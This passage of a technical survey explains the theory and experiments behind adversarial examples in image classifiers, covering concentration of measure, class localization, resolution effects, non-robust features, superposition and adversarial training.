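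Another of their theorems strengthens the objection. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, and no label covers more than ½ − δ of them, then at least 83% − 2δ of the images have a change of length 2L or less that alters both classifiers' answers. Fawzi and colleagues use this to explain why the same attack often fools several networks. But one of the two classifiers could be a person. For a network that agrees with people on 95% of images, the theorem would then guarantee that at least 73% of images have a small change that alters both the network's answer and the human's, but it would not guarantee a change that fools only the network.

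Pal and colleagues turned the objection into a result about data. They proved that if some classifier withstands changes of size ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localized. This follows because in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points more than ε inside any region fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of that region's volume. Scaling CIFAR-10's cube to fit in such a ball turns a change of length 0.5 into one of 0.018. If a classifier withstands such changes on nearly all of a class's images, those images must lie in less than one part in 10²⁴ of the region it assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural images are localized in this way.

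Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, take the opposite view and apply the limit to people. They count all possible digital images equally, so they need no assumption about where real photographs lie. For any label that covers at most half of all possible 32 by 32 colour images, their theorem implies that changing at most 92 of an image's 3,072 values can remove the label from over 99% of the images that have it. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. If at least half of all possible images look like static, the limit applies to the set of images the person would label.

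This is consistent with stable judgements of photographs. Nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its border, so a typical member of the set that people would label is probably an image so noisy that they can barely recognise anything in it. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the set and can lie much deeper inside. Dai and Gifford interpret their result as being about changes that are small but clearly visible.

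### What the error-set argument needs instead

This objection does not affect the error-set argument. The proof requires μ(E) to exceed α(b₁), but the true labelling has no errors, so its error set E is empty and μ(E) is zero. The stability of human judgement is therefore not evidence against the argument, which does not apply to a classifier that always agrees with people.

The argument needs a classifier with enough errors and a data distribution with strong concentration of measure. Well-separated classes don't meet the second requirement. Suppose two equally common classes are a distance D apart. One class holds half of the probability, and expanding it by less than D adds none of the other class. So α(ε) is ½ for every ε below D, and the argument would need an error rate above 50%.

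The remedy is to apply the argument within a single class, as Gilmer and colleagues did on the inner sphere. The argument then requires each class to be concentrated on its own and the classifier to make mistakes within it. For example, a classifier that is perfect on cats but poor on dogs might have no errors near any cat.

A single error set that lies far from much of the data can show that the data are not concentrated over short distances. Gilmer and colleagues showed this for the MNIST digits as a whole with a cut across a high-variance direction. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* leaves open whether natural images are concentrated.

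## Whether real images meet the premises

The distant error set that Gilmer and colleagues found for the MNIST digits is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Researchers can use such a set to test the premise of concentration directly, without training a classifier that makes those errors.

### Two flat cuts through the digits

They started with the 784 principal directions of the MNIST training digits, the first 100 or so of which hold most of the variance. They moved a cut outwards along the direction with the greatest variance until 1% of the training digits lay beyond it, then measured the result on the test digits. Labelling 1% of the test images as errors would not have worked, because a new digit has practically no chance of matching any of those images exactly.

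| Error set | μ(E) | d(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Cut across a low-variance direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The second row shows an extreme case of boundary tilting, where the weight vector points entirely along a low-variance direction. Errors beyond this cut are 100 times rarer than those beyond the first, but about 78 times closer. If the digits followed a bell curve in both directions, their standard deviations would be about 2.8 and 0.023.

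The ordinary network's distance falls between those of the two cuts. The adversarially trained network's measured distance, 5.0, is most of the way to 6.59, although Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller because the attack may have missed the nearest errors. This network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but they are almost four times as far away. On the two spheres, by contrast, a network's error rate largely determined the distance to its errors.

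### Searching for the error set that grows least

An average distance does not show what share of images an attacker can reach with changes of size at most ε. Let E_ε, the ε-expansion of a set E, be all points within ε of E. The smallest probability of E_ε among all sets E with probability at least α gives a lower bound on that share, because any classifier with an error rate of α has errors within ε of at least this fraction of images.

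Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this minimum from samples. Nobody can try every set, so they searched only unions of balls for L2 changes and the regions outside a collection of boxes for L∞ changes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true minimum as the number of balls or boxes, T, grows, if there are at least T⁴ images. They also tried sets defined by neural networks, but those sets grew much more on new images than on the images used to find them.

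The search for L∞ changes works as follows.

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep a share of them from the most crowded regions.
2. Group these images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Widen every box by ε on all sides, and count everything outside the widened boxes as error.
4. Adjust the share kept in the first step until the error set holds about α of the images.

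An image inside one of the original boxes is then at least ε from any error. The table compares the sets they found with networks that other researchers trained to be robust. Each pair lists the error rate, followed by the error rate under attack.

| Images and limit on the change | Trained network | Error set found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
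| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration could not be the only cause of the networks' errors under attack. The first row looked like an exception, because the network there came close to the best possible result.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, removed the exception by going back to flat cuts and searching them better. An attacker who may shift every value by ε can change a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The best cut therefore keeps this sum small and divides the images along a direction in which they vary a lot. They took the principal directions of the images, raised the weights to various powers, and kept the cut whose region grew least under such shifts.

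The first test of the method used a 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for which the answer can be calculated. A set with half of the probability must grow to at least 84.13% when expanded by one standard deviation in L∞, and the search found one that grew to 84.18%. The search with boxes found only sets that grew to cover all of the probability.

| Images and L∞ limit | Size of the error set | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
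|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

Concentration would therefore allow a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 5% to have a robust accuracy of 93.7% at the usual limit. The best network in Bunzel's catalogue reaches 75.28%. A better search could only widen this gap, because every set found is an example of what concentration allows. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these images.

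### Errors where no classifier would make them

The classifier in this calculation is wrong on every image beyond some flat boundary and agrees with people everywhere else, and nobody knows how to train it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the calculation never uses the labels, so shuffling them at random would not change the result.

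They illustrate this with two classes that follow bell curves of the same round shape. The error set that grows least is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other, where inputs are easiest to classify. But a trained classifier makes its mistakes mainly where the classes meet.

To keep the search realistic, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define an image's label uncertainty as

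1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 70% of people see a cat, 30% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.6. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. The images that leading networks got wrong had much higher uncertainty than images picked at random. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search, allowing only error sets about as uncertain as those of leading networks.

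The highest possible robust accuracy was then much lower than the earlier estimates, both for L∞ changes of 8/255 and for L2 changes of 0.5. This suggests that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining vulnerability of robustly trained networks than concentration does. The limit applies only to classifiers that make mistakes on images as ambiguous as those current networks get wrong, so a classifier that made fewer or different mistakes could exceed it. Ambiguity also cannot explain why an ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0%, because most of the images it fails on are clear to people.

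### Localized classes and separated classes

All these estimates start from an error set and take the true labelling as given. The two conditions from Pal and colleagues apply to the classes instead. A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are localized, and one does exist if they are separated by more than 2ε.

The first condition holds because a region's core, the points at least ε inside it, fills only a tiny share of the region when the number of dimensions n is large. A ball of radius ε around any point of the core stays inside the region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of the region's volume is therefore at least the n-th root of the core's volume plus ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume. Pal and colleagues scale the data so that the region fits inside the unit ball, so the core's share of the region is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nε).

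Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, and then there might not even be an accurate one. If the classes' sets are separated, a classifier can assign each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except points also within ε of another class's set. An image in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others then keeps its label under any change of up to ε.

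The sets may even cross, as in one of Pal and colleagues' examples, where every value runs from −1 to 1. The first class fills a thin slab where the first value is almost zero, and the second class fills one where the second value is almost zero. Only about 2% of each class lies within 0.02 of the other slab, so some classifier stays correct under changes of up to 0.01 on about 98% of the data. The proof doesn't show how to find such sets from training images.

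### Enlarged digits

As resolution and therefore dimension grow, the theorem about the cube allows ever smaller changes per pixel to fool a classifier, but only if the density limit U_c stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with enlarged MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels.

They proved that if every classifier of the original digits can be fooled within distance ε with probability p, then every classifier of the enlarged digits can be fooled within bε with the same probability, and that the converse also holds. This is because each kind of classifier can be turned into the other without losing any robustness per pixel. A classifier of small digits can classify large ones by first averaging each block, which shrinks every L2 distance by at least a factor of b. A classifier of large digits can classify small ones by first enlarging them,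 which multiplies every distance by exactly b. In terms of the theorem, U_c grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger, unlike the linear classifier that Tanay and Griffin trained on digits of 200 by 200 pixels. The best possible robustness per pixel had not changed, so the decline came from the training. With adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the best possible robustness. The doubling is consistent with that, but a network well short of the limit could show the same pattern.

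They then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. The two problems have ten classes each and almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. So dimension alone cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which spreads its classes out and lowers U_c. But they did not measure U_c for either set, and the difference may arise because photographs are harder to learn.

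### How thin photographs are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated resolution from content by shrinking the same large pictures to several sizes. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images labeled by which of ten generators made them.

To measure localization, they drew a box around all the images of each class, with its sides along the class's principal directions. They then calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, so the box has volume e^(−λn) and its sides have a geometric mean length of e^(−λ). The table gives averages over the classes.

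| Width and height in pixels | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Generated images | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The typical side for the seeds shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. Photographs become thinner per dimension as resolution rises, presumably because neighbouring pixels become more alike.

These values make the inevitability theorem uninformative. A class confined to such a box has a U_c of at least e^(λn), which for the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels is about 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The theorem then guarantees nothing for mean squared changes per value below about λ/π, or 0.25. Two unrelated images of static differ by only 0.17. At 96 by 96 pixels the threshold is 0.93, and the largest possible value is 1. In the experiments described below, a change of less than 0.001 was enough to make even the most robust networks misclassify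 90% of the images.

Pal and colleagues' necessary condition, by contrast, is easy to meet. They scale the data to fit a ball, but the same proof carried out in the cube, ignoring its edges, requires a λ of only about 0.08 for a classifier of 32 by 32 images to withstand changes of length 1. However, a box around a whole collection is nearly as thin as a box around one class. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ is 2.31 for all the seeds together, 1.86 for all the food and 2.46 for all the generated images. Most of the thinness is therefore common to all the classes and does not help separate them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to test on real images.

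The exact values of λ deserve caution because most of the images were altered copies of photographs. A box around 300 photographs has no volume in 27,648 dimensions, because 300 points spread out in at most 299 directions. The team therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. As a result, nearly all the sides of the seed boxes depend on these alterations rather than on differences between real seeds. More photographs would probably make the boxes wider. But a box may also overstate the size of a class, which may fill little of it.

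The number of images per dimension also fell, from about ten at the lowest resolution to just over one at the highest. With so few images, the narrowest sides are estimated to be narrower than they are. For independent, normally distributed data, standard results on random matrices give an effect of about 0.4, compared with a rise of 2.1 for the seeds. The altered copies are not independent, so the true effect may be larger. Even so, λ would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply at the distances where attacks succeed.

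### Do attacks get easier with resolution?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks. For each image collection, at each of four resolutions, they combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two methods that first clean the image, one by compressing it and the other by removing noise. Their attack changed an image step by step and stopped at the first wrong answer. They recorded the mean squared change the attack needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

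The next table gives this figure, multiplied by 100,000, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution. The L2 length in brackets is √(n × mean squared change), where n is three times the number of pixels.

| Width and height in pixels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
| Seeds | 66.7 (2.9) | 10.0 (2.2) | 7.4 (3.8) | 4.3 (4.6) |
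| Food | 31.5 (2.0) | 14.9 (2.7) | 8.7 (4.1) | 5.7 (5.2) |
| Generated images | 7.1 (0.9) | 3.8 (1.4) | 0.65 (1.1) | 0.33 (1.3) |

From the lowest resolution to the highest, attacks became between 6 and 22 times easier as measured by mean squared change. Measured by L2 length, they became harder, with some dips, and on food images the attacker needed a change more than twice as long. Some other networks became easier to fool by L2 length too. On the generated images, the L2 change that fooled an ordinary ResNet50 fell from 0.29 to 0.16, perhaps because the traces that identify a generator are faint.

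The change per value is more relevant to visibility, and by that measure high-resolution networks are more fragile. The L2 length is more useful for comparison with theory. Under the theorem about the cube, the length would stay constant as the dimension grew if U_c were fixed. If higher resolution only repeated pixels, as in the enlarged digits, the best achievable length would grow by a factor of 6.25. The observed length grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6, which matches neither case.

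Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a moderately larger change than causing any error, between 1.5 and 2 times as large when averaged over target classes. No combination of original and target class was practically out of reach. According to the team's theorem, this ratio should approach 1 as resolution rises. It fell for seeds and food, but for the generated images it was larger at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

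Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the images or from the networks. The averaging argument for enlarged digits settles part of this question. Suppose a classifier shrinks each photograph from 400 by 400 pixels to 64 by 64 by averaging, then passes it to the most robust low-resolution network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the attacker needs at least as large a change per value as when attacking that network directly. For the seeds, that minimum is 15 times the mean squared change that fooled the best network trained at full resolution, or an L2 length of about 18 instead of 4.6. The shrunken photographs would differ slightly from those the network trained on, because the team used another method of resizing. Low-resolution networks were also typically less accurate on unaltered images. But if the low-resolution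 network works as well despite the different resizing, high dimension does not force every classifier to lose robustness per pixel.

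## Whether the directions of attack carry useful information

Shrinking a photograph removes its finest detail. A network trained at full resolution may be more fragile because it relies on that detail, and relying on it makes sense if it helps to identify the class. Tanay and Griffin thought that overfitted boundaries tilt along directions that are useless for classifying new images. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that these directions contain patterns that people do not use but that do predict the class. A classifier becomes more accurate by using these patterns, and an attacker can fool it by altering them.

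Removing a tilt in the decision boundary may reduce accuracy if the tilt follows a predictive pattern, but should not if it only fits noise.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image, within a size limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

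The figures below come from the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes, which lie far apart along b and hardly vary along z. In the second row, the class averages also differ slightly along z. In the third row, the averages are the same along z, and the feature is the score of the classifier that tilted by 86.6 degrees to fit one odd training image.

| Feature | Average of y·f(x) | After changes of up to 0.1 |
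|---|---|---|
| Position along b | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Position along z, where the classes differ | 0.89 | −3.6 |
| Tilted score, where the classes do not differ along z | 0.95 | −0.65 |

The third feature combines b, which makes it useful, with z, which makes it non-robust but carries no information about the class. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs combinations of this kind. Because the definition counts such a feature as useful and non-robust, it can't distinguish a tilt that follows a faint but real pattern from one that only fits noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and rely on an experiment to distinguish the two.

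### Training on images that look mislabelled

The experiment on CIFAR-10 has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, which turns every "cat" into a "deer".
3. Change the image by an L2 length of at most 0.5, so that the network gives it the target label.
4. Replace the image's true label with the target label. To a person, the picture still shows a cat and the label is simply wrong.
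5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They also ran it on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, with changes of length up to 3. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
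| Altered, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The next-class result is more striking because everything a person can see in those training images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible objects would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way, the new network matched only 16.2% of them, so it had learned more from the faint changes than from the visible objects.

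A control experiment used an adversarially trained network, which rarely changes its answers in response to such small changes, to make the changes. The new network scored 5.8% against the true labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why fitting noise should not produce the main result. If the first network relied on a direction that is useless for new images, the altered images would teach the second network to rely on it too, and the second network would do badly on the test.

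The patterns could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

The team also tried the reverse, building training images that keep mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. A network trained normally on these images reached 85.4% accuracy, and 21.9% under adversarial changes of L2 length 0.5, compared with 0% for one trained normally on the original images. Filtering the training data therefore improves robustness, but only to a limited extent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with L∞ changes of 8/255, and robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the filtered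 images still contained non-robust features.

### Three replies

One objection is that the attack may add faint visible features of the target class to each image. When targets are random, even a slight addition links those features to the new label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The next-class version avoids this problem because an image's visible features still indicate its original class after a small change.

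In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable pattern. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and designed an attack that pushes one network towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the true class. He then repeated the next-class experiment with L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
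|---|---|---|
| Gets the target label from the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets it from a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack works almost as well on the network it targets, but a network trained on its images learns only to give the visible objects their wrong labels. So some of the errors that networks make on slightly changed images do not depend on predictive patterns.

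Nakkiran also built a problem in which every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images could be fooled on almost every test image by a change of 0.01, though it was still robust after one pass through the data. This is similar to Tanay and Griffin's experiment with pure static, but in a deep network. Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

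The third reply, from Shamir and colleagues, explains the relabelling result geometrically, using their dimpled manifold model. Their example has two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below each cat picture and ε above each guacamole picture.

1. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every guacamole up by 2ε, and the two labels change places.
2. The new network's boundary first clings to this distorted sheet of images, then bends by ε to put each image on the side of its new label. It ends up ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole.
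3. Measured from the original images, that is ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole, exactly where the first boundary ran. The new network therefore classifies the original images correctly.

The original images all lie at height zero here, so height predicts nothing about them. If the explanation is right, the relabelling experiment can succeed without any useful pattern in the direction of attack. But this depends on how far the boundary bends. If it bent by 2ε, it would pass through the original images, and the new network would do no better than chance. It is also unclear how the argument extends to ten classes. Ruling out guacamole leaves only "cat" when there are two classes, but it leaves nine labels when there are ten, and the new network was still right 43.7% of the time. Shamir and colleagues say their explanation does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.

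### Which tilts help on new images

The two readings are compatible, because a low-variance direction may or may not predict the class. In the bell-curve example, the most accurate classifier has a deviation angle of 86 degrees when the classes differ slightly along z. The SVM that fitted pure static had about the same angle but was no more accurate on new images.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the predictive case as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. When each class has a bell-shaped distribution, the most accurate classifier measures changes in each direction's standard deviations, so a tiny step along a low-variance direction counts as a large one, but the limit on the size of the attacker's change treats all directions alike. In a simplified version of this problem, they proved that for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the variance is the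 same in every direction.

Performance on images not used in training shows whether a direction of attack carries useful information or reflects noise. For a linear classifier, the test is to reduce the tilt and measure the test error again. The direction was informative if the error rises, and the tilt was fitting noise if the error stays the same or falls. The digit SVMs of Tanay and Griffin showed both effects, as their test error fell while the tilt grew to a moderate angle and rose again beyond it.

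Nobody can remove only the tilt from a deep network. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, which suggests that some of the directions the network stopped using were useful. But adversarial training also changes much else about a network, so the drop may have other causes.

Crawford and colleagues propose a measurement for individual attacks. They retrain the attacked network four times from different random starting weights and average the four networks' answers. They then measure how far the attack shifts this average, as a fraction of the usual difference between images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed something all the networks use, while a value near 0 means it exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

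On CIFAR-10, many of the smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, while most of the larger ones used shared features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also affect the two kinds differently. After these changes, examples from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

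A weakness of this measurement is that the retrained networks all learn from the same images. An SVM has a single best solution for a given training set, so retraining would exactly reproduce a tilt that came from fitting noise, and the tilt would be counted as a shared feature. Comparing networks trained on separate sets of images would be a stricter test. Attacks also transfer between such networks, which supports the view that many attacks use real patterns.

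### Useful for what?

A pattern can predict labels without being useful for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built one set of images from the features of a robust network and another from those of an ordinary one. They trained new networks on each set in four ways, one using labels and three using only the images, for example by filling in missing patches. For the three methods without labels, they trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

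In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when training used labels but only 0.074 for a method that learns to match altered copies of the same image. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their standard is stricter than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that the features predict labels. Training without labels may do little to make a model learn a faint pattern, even if that pattern predicts labels well.

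In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks performed well above chance on all five, with 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. The targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage of visible features. On the same tissue images, an ordinary network was 88.6% accurate and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. Blurring, noise and similar corruption reduced accuracy to 24.9% for the ordinary network and 45.8% for the adversarially trained one. Non-robust features therefore seem to help mainly on images that closely resemble the training set.

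### Features that share directions inside a network

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features rather than in the images. A layer with two units can represent two features as directions at right angles. To represent a third, it must use a direction that overlaps with the others. This is called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

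aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

The second term is interference. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to feature j's reading.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small models that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then rebuild them. Making the features rarer in the data caused the models to pack more of them into the same units, and the models generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, an ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

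Researchers can't directly set the amount of superposition in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition. Images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the final layer as unaltered images. This fits the superposition account, but the extra activity could be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

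Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which the true class of any altered input is known exactly. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network must compress the evidence for k classes into m numbers. They calculated the best direction of attack from the network's weights, and the attacks they found matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the best attack on any linear network follows its weights. The control is stronger evidence, because 1,000 attempts at each size of change produced no adversarial examples when m equalled k and no features had to overlap.

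They also offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised this to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all the classes forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks arrange their features similarly, even if the altered inputs contain no real evidence for the target class.

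The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so class overlap in that layer explains little about them, though features may overlap in earlier layers. With no narrow layer, a stronger weight penalty raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 by reducing the number of dimensions the network used. This result describes the pattern of the attacks and does not show that the penalty made the network easier to fool.

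Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network learns something useful from the relabelled images because attacks combine many features that are individually useful. If so, the direction of attack as a whole need not match any single pattern in real images, even though the features it activates help to classify them.

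## What it takes to move the boundary away from the data

Filtering fragile features out of the training images raises robust accuracy only a little. Training directly against an attacker works much better, and all 186 robust networks in Bunzel's catalogue were trained this way. The method requires more computation than ordinary training, and usually more data and a larger network.

### Training on the worst nearby image

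Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss L on images x with labels y. Adversarial training places a second optimisation inside the first:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ|∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading method for CIFAR-10.

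1. Start from a random change of at most 8/255 per value.
2. Shift every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten shifts, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

Each round of training costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

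Ordinary training is meant only to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary. Adversarial training is meant to put every point in a cube around the image on that side too. The cube is 16/255 wide along each of the 3,072 axes, and it also extends in directions in which the data never vary.

For a linear classifier and L2 changes, the worst change of size ε lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε|w|, where w is the weight vector. An image therefore counts as correct only if it is more than ε from the boundary. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes, a boundary tilted by 85 degrees had an ordinary error rate of 0.09%, but it would misclassify about two thirds of the data under changes of up to 0.1. Adversarial training would therefore penalise the tilt heavily.

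Adversarial training can also change the weights perpendicular to the data, because attacked images have components in those directions. Ordinary training leaves these weights at their random starting values.

The constraint is incomplete because the inner search can miss the worst change and the cubes surround only the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's calculation suggests that covering the region around the data with such cubes could take far more images than covering the data themselves.

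### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model must be large to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the model's output changes anywhere in input space. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1 and the boundary is where the output is zero. If the Lipschitz constant is L, every training image that the model fits exactly is at least 1/L from the boundary.

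The theorem has three main premises:

- The model has p adjustable parameters of moderate size, and its output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. For any function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its output differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−nt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant.
- The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictions have a mean squared error σ² above zero.

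If a model's mean squared error on N training examples is below σ² by a fixed margin, it has fitted some of the noise, and with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least √(Nn/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof is simplest when the labels are coin flips and the model fits them all exactly.

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its output is nearly always close to its average, so it cannot often be −1 and also often be +1. At least one of these values has a probability of at most about e^(−n/L²), leaving out constants.
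2. About half of the N examples need that value, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−Nn/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can produce only about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − Nn/L²).
4. This chance is tiny unless L² is at least about Nn/p.

A model with about N parameters can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must then be around √n. Lowering the constant to about 1 requires around Nn parameters. That number is also enough for data spread evenly over a sphere, because the model can store every training point with its label and place a smooth bump at each one.

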